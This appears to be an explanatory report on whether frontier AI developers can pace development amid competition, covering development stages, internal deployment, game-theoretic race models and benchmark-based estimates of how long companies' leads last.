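# Can the leaders of frontier AI companies control the speed of development while rivals compete?

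## What it means for a company to set the pace

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. Only a handful of organisations do this, according to *Leading AI companies* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. These companies compete for customers, researchers and chips. In 2026 some of their employees and leaders began to argue publicly that the models were improving too fast for safety work to keep up. In July more than 1,300 employees signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for "pacing" automated AI development, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling on the industry to slow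 down.

Whether one company's leaders can slow down while its rivals carry on depends on which parts of the work those leaders control and what changes elsewhere when they use that control.

### The companies

Five American developers matter most. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Google DeepMind, the AI division of Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes the Gemini models. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control in August 2026 to become its chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over its operations, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet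 Shakes Up AI Division* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models, and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, makes the Grok models.

In China, Alibaba and Tencent are publicly traded internet conglomerates. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was still private in early 2026, as was OpenAI, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) recounts how DeepSeek, a smaller firm, surprised the industry in 2025 with R1, an efficient model close to the frontier. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, makes the Kimi models. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world* (2026) placed the latest one in the world's top tier. Z.ai releases its GLM models with open weights, which means anyone can download and run the trained models.

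Ownership differs across this list. The head of Google DeepMind answers to a parent company with other businesses to protect, while Anthropic's chief executive now answers to the board of a company with public shareholders.

### Where a company can go faster or slower

The decision that takes longest to affect a company's pace is how much compute to buy, meaning the chips and computing time used to train and run models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the more compute a project requires, the longer it takes to get from starting the project to deploying its product. An executive who orders fewer chips today therefore slows the company only later, and in the meantime it can still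 train models on the chips already in its data centres.

Next comes pretraining, the first and usually largest training stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It needs so much compute and data that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, policies restricting access to either affect it especially strongly. A large pretraining run has a start date, which makes it easy to postpone and easy to announce. (Anthropic has postponed one, from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest.)

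After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning (RL), in which they give the model tasks, score its attempts and adjust it towards whatever scored well. A company can stop RL on one kind of task, such as breaking into computer systems, and continue with the rest. The stages of development overlap, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so pausing one frees staff and chips for another unless someone decides otherwise.

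Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public also has access to it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the uses that matter most: AI research, engineering, generating training data, testing other models, safety research, and maintaining the infrastructure that supports this work. Leaders can restrict internal deployment by user or by purpose. For example, they could let safety researchers use a new model while keeping it from the teams that train its successor.

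Release, which means making a model available to customers or the public, comes last and is the only one of these steps that outsiders reliably see. Release dates are often a poor measure of a company's pace. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally six months before its public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and Pistillo (2025) expect that the most advanced future systems will also be used first by the companies that build them.

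Holding back a release can even speed up research, because the company can use the compute that would have served customers to develop its next model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a proposal to limit the compute left for research by requiring companies to spend a minimum share, perhaps 70%, on outside customers. But sales also pay for future compute, so a long enough delay will eventually slow research.

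### AI that builds AI

Internal deployment matters partly because models are both products and tools for building new models. Developers use AI to build better AI, which then helps build the next generation. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form no human takes part.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the use of AI to build AI as a spectrum (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). At one end are chores that companies have given to models for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model designs and trains its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor does the same. Amodei accepts that AI cannot yet do this. The industry is somewhere in between, and most of the evidence about where comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported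 in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but that people were still much better at choosing which problems to work on.

The loop could speed up the whole field, since faster research yields a better model, which makes research faster again. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a summary of a talk, guesses that software improvements account for about half of recent AI progress, and that they might come ten times as fast once AI could fully automate the research. The talk also lists reasons this might not happen: good ideas become harder to find, new models need training from scratch, and experiments use up compute no matter how quickly an AI thinks of them. Anthropic adds that work piles up wherever people remain in the process. For example, its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

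How much the loop has already sped up AI development is disputed. IFP observed in August 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmarking showed capability growing faster, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no acceleration.

For anyone trying to set the pace, the most important date for a model may be the day the company's researchers start using it. This is the reasoning behind a waiting period, a set time after training during which a company may not use a new model to make later models more capable. Amodei proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days. Under the nine-month rule that AI Futures Project suggests, the usual order would probably reverse, and customers would get a model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one.

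### What a lead is

A lead is the time a rival needs to reach the leading developer's current level. Analysts usually measure it in months and estimate it from how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level. Epoch AI found in October 2026, for example, that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That gap equals the lead only if the rival goes on to improve as fast as the leader did. The rival will need less time if it has just bought a lot of compute, or more if it has lost access to chips.

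The size of a company's lead also depends on whether one compares released models or internal ones. Suppose a leading company releases a model in January and a rival releases an equally good one in July. The public lead is six months. If the leader's staff had been using their model since the previous July, and the rival finished its own only in June, the internal lead is eleven months. The internal lead matters more for research on the next generation. It can also be much shorter than the public lead, if the rival tests its models for longer before release than the leader does.

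Outsiders can rarely tell which of these situations they are in. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how far their internal models differ from their public ones, and what share of their computing for running models goes to internal use. They concede that a company may feel it has to move compute towards internal research if it sees a rival doing so. Executives deciding whether they can risk slowing down are also uncertain, because they have to guess at other companies' unreleased models.

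### Three speeds

People who argue about slowing AI down often mean different things by it. They may mean slowing one company's progress, slowing the progress of the best model anywhere, or delaying the date when some AI in the world first has a particular dangerous capability, such as the ability to run a large cyberattack unaided. A company controls its own progress fairly directly, but its rivals limit how much it can affect the other two.

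A company that slows down can delay its own model by more than it delays the arrival of a capability. Suppose that company A, working at full speed, would build a model with some dangerous capability in twelve months, and company B would do so in eighteen. If A takes three months longer, the capability arrives three months later, in month fifteen. If A takes a full year longer, B builds it first, in month eighteen, so the capability arrives only six months later. A can therefore delay the capability by at most its six-month lead, provided that B's speed does not depend on A.

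Company B's progress often does depend on A's. Rivals gain from the leader's work through publications, departing staff, theft, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. These gains are called spillover. AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker models to distill and less to steal. If reduced spillover delayed B by three months, the capability would arrive in month twenty-one, and A's slowdown would have delayed it by nine months in total. But B could also finish earlier if A's customers, investors and researchers moved to B.

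A delay may not last, either. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a policy that limits training compute would be followed by rapid progress if someone suddenly lifted or evaded the limit and progress could then largely catch up to where it would have been. The same applies to a company that keeps buying chips and collecting ideas while it postpones a training run. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

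Writers mean different things by "pacing". Amodei uses it to describe what happens inside a company, which takes adequate time to make its models safe without halting training. AI Futures Project means moderating when models above a given capability appear within a country or worldwide. IFP calls the term vague. It would limit only the riskiest automated research and move the freed resources to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely, and it accepts that capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

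### If we stop, others carry on

The argument against one company slowing down alone is that the others would continue, so the world would get the same technology at about the same time from somebody else, perhaps somebody less careful. Anthropic similarly argues in *When AI builds itself* that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who the front-runner is. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, which is a reason to check its premises, chiefly that rivals are close behind and would not slow down too.

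One reply disputes the first premise, arguing that a company in the lead can slow down without being overtaken. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls using this head start for safety work "burning a lead". The company can do this only until its rivals catch up. He distinguishes it from "dropping out of the race", where a company slows down even though others will overtake it.

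The other reply is that rivals may follow. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He tells new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those firms then usually take an interest in it. He also concedes that the effect is strongest for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to lead on safety also draws others into racing on capability, which is not worth it if the safety standard at the top is too low.

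Whether following makes sense for a rival depends on how dangerous it believes the technology is. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries that also applies to companies. From one country's point of view, the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, it does better to rush too. If the other is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and most people would hold back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith adds that a competitor who thinks the risk is imaginary will rush in every case.

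Judging whether a company can set the pace requires evidence on three questions. Can its leaders order a slowdown, given the powers of its board, owners and staff? Can the company withstand one, when it has chips to pay for and its customers and researchers can go elsewhere? Does the slowdown delay anyone else, or at least postpone the date by which a dangerous capability exists? The answers can differ within a single company. Founders with firm control of a rich company might be able to order a slowdown and sustain it, but a rival might still reach the same capability a few months later.

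## What mathematical models of a race say about a lead

A company that slows down uses up its lead. It is easy to calculate how long the lead would last if rivals kept their current pace, but harder to predict whether they would. Economists and AI researchers study that question with game theory, a method for working out what each competitor would choose, given that the others are also choosing in their own interest.

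### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a leader is L months ahead of its nearest rival and slows to a fraction s of full speed while the rival continues at full speed. The lead then shrinks by 1 − s months each month, so the rival catches up after L/(1 − s) months. At half speed, a leader with a 12-month lead stays ahead for 24 months, and one with a 2-month lead stays ahead for 4.

By then the leader has given up 1 − s months of progress in each of those L/(1 − s) months, which adds up to L months. The total delay equals the lead, however the leader spreads it out. With a 12-month lead, a company can stop for 12 months, work at half speed for 24, or work at three-quarters speed for 48, and in each case the best model in the world ends up 12 months behind where it would have been.

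A leader may also want to know how slowly it can go and still reach a particular capability first. If the capability is D months of full-speed work away, a leader working at a fraction s of full speed will need D/s months, and a full-speed rival L months behind will need D + L. The leader will get there no later than the rival if s is at least D/(D + L). For a capability 12 months away, a 12-month lead allows the leader to cut its speed by 50%, but a 2-month lead allows a cut of only 14%.

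These results assume that the rival's speed stays the same. If the rival moves at a fraction r of its normal speed, it catches up after L/(r − s) months, and the delay by then is L(1 − s)/(r − s). The table shows the results for a leader working at half speed.

| Rival's speed | A 12-month lead lasts | Delay gained | A 2-month lead lasts | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125% of normal | 16 months | 8 months | 2.7 months | 1.3 months |
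| 100% | 24 months | 12 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 75% | 48 months | 24 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 50% | indefinitely | no limit | indefinitely | no limit |

A rival could slow down because of reduced spillover or a decision to wait, or speed up by gaining the leader's customers and staff. In this example, the delay doubles if the rival slows by a quarter, so a company's influence on its rivals can matter as much as the size of its lead.

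Under recursive self-improvement, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger lead in capability as the race goes on. The arithmetic above still holds if each company's speed depends only on how good its own models are, because both companies then follow the same curve, some months apart. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half only 3, so a rival three months behind is only halfway up the scale when the leader finishes.

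In the same model, halving the compute a lab spends on research reduces its speed by less than half. Gan assumes that a lab needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast, and that its total compute doubles every six months whatever it does. Cutting research from 50% to 25% of compute then moves the finish from 18 months to 22.1. This gains the lab only about four months, which a lead of that length would cover. By Gan's formula, a lab that wanted to double the period to 36 months would have to cut research to about 3.4% of its compute. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate a scenario and does not present them as estimates for any real lab.

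### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple explanation of why a leader would feel forced to hurry, and later work builds on it. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level p between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − p, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − p and otherwise works.

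A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e is the teams' enmity, or how much each minds a rival's win. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety level p, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below p − Δ. Its AI would then work with probability just under p − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability p, so its expected payoff is p(1 − e). Overtaking has the higher expected payoff when p − Δ is greater than p(1 − e), which simplifies to p > Δ/e.

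The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e before the second team has a reason to overtake. It would not choose less, since that would only make a disaster more likely. Because p cannot exceed 1, the leader's safety level is the smaller of Δ/e and 1, which is the paper's formula.

For example, let the gap be 0.3 and enmity 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. To overtake, the second team would have to drop to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2. Conceding is worth 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team would do better to overtake, for a payoff of just under 0.3, than to concede, for 0.24. If enmity fell to 0.3, the leader could choose complete safety with the same gap, and the second team would still gain nothing by overtaking.

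Capability has no natural unit in this model, but the score puts it on the same scale as safety. A gap of 1 is a lead that a rival could not close even by abandoning every precaution. If abandoning them would save a team six months, a 12-month lead is a gap of 2, and the leader can be completely safe however hostile the race is. A 2-month lead is a gap of one third, which allows a safety level of only one third at maximum enmity. If full precautions add two years instead, even a 12-month lead allows a safety level of only one half at maximum enmity. Whether a year's lead is enough therefore depends on how much time safety takes and how much the companies mind losing.

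### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capabilities are public, this is because extra teams reduce the leader's average lead over second place. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, that lead averages two thirds with two teams and one third with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also compare three states of knowledge, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The table applies their formulas with capabilities ranging from 0 to 2 and enmity at its maximum.

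| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it. Once teams know their own capability, weak ones take risks to compensate. Once they know everyone's, a strong leader also takes risks if the second team is close. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge where enmity is low and capability matters little. Adding teams can also make a disaster less likely if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team then has less chance of winning. With capabilities ranging from 0 to 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

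The finding about information depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption. Two countries race, and a better score only makes a country more likely to win, by an amount that depends on a number called decisiveness. When decisiveness is 6, a score 0.1 higher than the rival's wins 65% of the time, and a score 0.5 higher wins 95% of the time. As decisiveness grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e, which confirms the earlier formula by a separate route.

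When luck partly decides the race, publishing capabilities has two opposite effects. Countries that find they are far apart compete less, while countries that find they are close cut back sharply on safety. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues work through, the calming effect is stronger as long as decisiveness stays below about 6. Above that, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. Greater decisiveness also generally adds to the risk, because countries gain little by cutting corners when the outcome is mostly luck. The risk rises further if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because each side's own precautions then protect it less.

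The paper illustrates the effects of secrecy with two Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing itself behind, built its own missiles as fast as it could. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 revealed a real and narrow Soviet lead, and also set off a race. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they are weak evidence about how often each occurs, because they were chosen to fit the theory.

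AI companies have only partial knowledge of each other's capabilities, since they can test rivals' released models but not their internal ones. Revealing internal models could make close rivals more reckless if a small advantage in capability would settle the race, but would probably make them less reckless if luck and later breakthroughs matter more.

### Followers who gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds conditions in which a bigger gap is more dangerous, whereas in the formula Δ/e a bigger gap is always safer. In the paper's model, two countries learn about a new technology, passing through three levels of knowledge at random times. In each period, a country can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a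 disaster that hurts both countries.

According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the shared risk falls when a capable and very hostile follower catches up with the leader. While it is behind, such a follower has to use its most powerful version, which it barely understands, to have any chance of winning immediately. Once it catches up, it knows more than it needs to build something equally powerful, so it can build it more safely. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the follower's technology is too weak to have much chance, the follower waits, and catching up makes the race riskier.

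A leader considering a slowdown would therefore need to know both the size of its lead and how its rival would react to being behind. A rival a year behind might stop trying to be first, or might release a model it barely understands because it expects to lose otherwise. Stafford and colleagues add that the leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the follower causes a disaster. These results depend on the assumption that a follower can win at any moment, however far behind it is. Stafford and colleagues expect a different pattern of risk-taking if a large enough gap ended the race.

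In their model, safety research can also raise the overall risk, because countries that had held back the most powerful version of a technology may start using it once it becomes somewhat safer. In one example with low enmity, neither country uses its most powerful version while one is behind, as long as each use carries a risk of disaster above about 20%. If safety research brings that risk below about 17%, both use it at every stage of the race.

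There is a little experimental evidence on how followers behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Participants who fell behind tended to take more risks, but the preregistered comparison between higher and lower levels of risk did not come out as predicted. Participants in a game also have far less to lose than a company's executives, so the experiment is only modest evidence that followers act recklessly.

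### Followers who give up

Long before anyone applied these ideas to AI, economists studied a more comfortable possibility for leaders, that their rivals might drop out. In a patent race, several firms spend money on research and only the first to make the discovery gets the patent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when such a race stays competitive and when everyone but the leader drops out.

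In the first example, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience, and no firm can gain experience faster than another. The patent is valuable enough to cover the cost of one firm's research but not two. If one firm starts slightly earlier and both keep going, the early firm will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile whatever its rival does. From then on it will never quit, so the late firm would lose money by staying. The late firm foresees this and drops out at the start. Even a tiny lead is enough to make it drop out, although it might have made the discovery first by luck if it had stayed.

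That changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader, moving from behind to become the favourite. This can happen in two ways. Research may go in stages, so that a lucky follower finishes the first stage early and begins the next one ahead. Or firms may learn about each other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader notices.

Fudenberg and colleagues model a race in which each firm sees only what its rival did in earlier periods. In each period a firm can take zero, one or two steps, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. If the follower is two or more steps behind, it quits and the leader continues at one step per period. If the firms are level and close to the finish, both take two steps per period. If the follower is one step behind, it sometimes quits and sometimes takes two steps, and the leader has to take two steps some of the time to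 discourage it.

For example, suppose the patent is worth 20, a fast period costs 3 and a slow one costs 1. A leader two steps from the finish, with a rival one step behind, can take the slow pace with a probability of 3/7 (43%). If the patent is worth 40, the probability falls to 3/17 (18%). A bigger prize makes the follower keener to catch up, so a leader with a narrow lead has less chance to slow down. The more quickly firms can observe each other, the smaller the lead that makes the follower quit.

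A one-year lead would make a frontier developer's rivals drop out only if the race could be profitable for only one company, rivals could see how far behind they were, and they had no way to jump ahead. AI developers can earn money from a model that is not the best, and some belong to companies with large incomes from other businesses. They can also jump ahead, since each new generation of models gives a follower a chance to find a better method. They hide their best models from one another, which makes it hard to see who is behind. The patent race model also leaves out shared danger, so its leader saves money by slowing down but does not make anything safer.

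### Firms that can wait for each other

More than forty years later, Drew Fudenberg returned to the subject in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two AI firms that can each change speed at any moment, anywhere between a full stop and a maximum. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' maximum speed. There is no danger as long as the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that limit, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk may be higher the further the leader is past the limit.

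The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, called pacing, a firm that is behind still races, but a firm that is ahead goes only a certain distance past the safety line, then stops until safety research or its rival catches up. When the firms are level and on the safety line, both move forward only as fast as safety research does.

When the risk is low, only racing can last. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. At high levels, only pacing can last. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing, although even very fast safety research does not rule out a race.

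In the simplest version of the model, the risk of disaster is constant beyond the safety line. Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, and that safety research moves at half the firms' maximum speed, so pacing would cut profit growth to 5%. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, firms starting level on the safety line would be better off pacing only if racing carried a risk of disaster above about 5% a year. A risk of 4% a year would alarm almost anyone else, but these firms would still do better by racing because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

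In this model, a lead gives a company room to stop. The follower does not slow down while the leader waits, so it catches up after L months. If the race is dangerous enough, the follower then has its own reasons to hold back, and the delay can last much longer than the original lead.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. When firms can see only each other's deployed models, a firm that stops holding back has longer to build an advantage before its rival can react, so it has more reason to stop. Armstrong and colleagues found that information is dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch and react to each other, and restraint depends on their being able to do so. Real companies are more like the firms that react, which is a reason for openness about internal models.

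Gan examines how far the others follow when one company slows down alone. In the model, three labs divide their compute between capability research, safety and customers. A lab that speeds up improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but bears only a third of the extra danger. If the labs race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share of compute for capability research at the level best for all three together, they would finish in 69 months with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe. The rule would be extremely strict, since by Gan's formula 69 months corresponds to spending about 0.06% of compute on capability research.

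If only one lab adopts that share, the other two slow down part of the way, and risk falls by much less. Each lab races harder when there are more of them. If every lab published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. But Gan notes that real open releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

Gan's figures also give a rough estimate of how much a company can reduce danger by using its lead for safety research. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been, while two months cuts it only to about 84%. Some of this gain is lost because a slower lab spends longer with models that are already dangerous.

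### Assumptions that carry the results

The results of these models depend most on the assumption that there is a single prize. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if teams do not mind who wins, the leader chooses complete safety however small its lead. When Gan removes the contest for the prize, over 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule disappears. The share is 69% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, and lower still if Gan first makes each lab bear the full danger it creates. AI companies compete for money, status and influence, and several can have some of each. These models describe the companies better the closer their leaders come to believing that the first to build very advanced AI takes everything.

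Most of the models also assume that a company can gain on its rivals by being less careful. Precautions take time, but some safety work also makes an AI model more reliable and easier to sell, and for that work the trade-off disappears. Nobody knows how much speed a company gains by skipping the rest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) shows how much can depend on this. It models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. If the countries are evenly matched and only one races, it wins 73% of the time when the model's parameter for technological uncertainty is 0.15, but only 57% when the parameter is 0.5.

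The formula Δ/e also depends on the leader and the follower both knowing the gap between them. Executives who overestimate a rival will cut safety unnecessarily, as the United States did with its missiles.

No one has measured enmity between companies, which is one of the inputs to these models, and the size of the prize and the yearly risk of disaster are matters of judgment. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their compute into research, so the fast pace of the race is not derived from evidence about labs. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The results can show which forces would matter in such a race, and roughly how much, but they are not evidence that companies are in one.

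The models also treat each company as a single decision-maker with one goal. A real chief executive who wants to slow down may face opposition from the board, investors or staff. Money matters little in these models. Fudenberg and Koh's firms pay nothing directly for development, and Gan leaves income from customers out of the labs' goals, so no firm in either model can run out of cash during a pause.

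## How far apart the developers are

Models of AI races assume a lead of a given size. The lead between real companies has to be estimated, usually by comparing their released AI models' test scores.

### From test scores to months

A single test can no longer distinguish the best models once they all score close to 100%, and developers often report results on different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standardised tests, into one score. Epoch AI estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time, using a statistical method similar to one examiners use. A model earns a high score by doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if able models do badly on it. Epoch can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, although it scores only models with results on at least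 four benchmarks.

Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. It reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a rise of 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 a year before then. A one-point gap therefore equals 0.86 months at 14 points a year, or 0.8 months at 15.

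In September 2026 the two best models were much closer than that. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Another edition of the index put both a point higher. A two-point gap equals 1.7 months of progress at the slower rate and 1.6 at the faster one. But Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. No earlier OpenAI model had reached 164, so Anthropic got to that level two days before OpenAI. Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering, which may matter more for automating AI research.

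The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the leader in the summer of 2026, ran from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to five and a half months of progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry 2026) explains that Epoch changed its statistical method in November so that it could compare pairs of models directly. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026) gives Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released later in September. By then Astra's score had moved to 169. A company that wanted to use a two-month lead to slow down would have trouble establishing that it had that lead.

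### How long anyone stays ahead

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then through June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* attributes the shorter leads to much fiercer competition, with smaller, more frequent improvements.

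The seven-week figure understates how long companies lead, because they often break their own records. OpenAI held the record for six months, from December 2025 to June 2026, with four models in a row that each held it for less than two months.

A better estimate of a company's lead is the time until another company matches its record. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set 13 records between September 2024 and June 2026, and another company matched each record after a median of 3.4 months. The quickest match took about two weeks, when OpenAI's o3 passed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025. The slowest took seven months, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed o3. The seven-month figure depends on a small difference in scores, since xAI's Grok 4 had come within 0.15 points of o3 after 12 weeks.

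The size of a lead in points did not reliably predict how long it would last. When o1 came out in December 2024, it was 7.5 points ahead of any other company's model. That is more than six months of progress at the usual rate, but Google passed it in a little over three months. GPT-5.5 Pro was 5.8 points ahead in April 2026, or about five months of progress, and Anthropic passed it in less than seven weeks. Converting points to months this way assumes that a rival starts from its latest release and improves at the average rate, but the rival often has a better model almost ready.

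The lead kept changing hands in the autumn of 2026. Fable 5.1 led for two days and Astra for 67. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above Astra's revised score of 169. By the usual conversion, that is a lead of a little over four months, one of the larger gaps since 2024. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and the two models then held the top two places. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 displaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a separate ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis.

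A higher-ranked model is not necessarily more useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *AI #197*, published in early December, Zvi Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and he was still mostly using the older Claude Opus 5.5. If customers and researchers judge models as he does, a lead on the index may be less valuable to a company than its length in months suggests.

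### GPT-4's year

GPT-4 is the closest public example of a company with a one-year lead. OpenAI released nothing that scored higher during that year. Its June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the first GPT-4 Turbo both scored below the original. The first OpenAI model to beat the original was another version of GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, after Anthropic had taken the lead. The best score among OpenAI's released models rose by only 1.4 points in almost 13 months.

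That is not evidence of a deliberate slowdown, because OpenAI may have been training the next generation at full speed or making the current one cheaper to run. OpenAI's jump to reasoning models in September 2024 must have depended on earlier research, though the scores don't show when OpenAI did it.

OpenAI could test its rivals' released models, which were well behind. The best of them in 2023, Anthropic's Claude Instant, scored 121 on Epoch's index, about five points below GPT-4, but Epoch calculated the index years later, so OpenAI could not consult it at the time. OpenAI also could not test the models its rivals were still training, including the one that ended its lead. Its executives would have had to decide whether to slow down without knowing whether their lead would last a year or three months.

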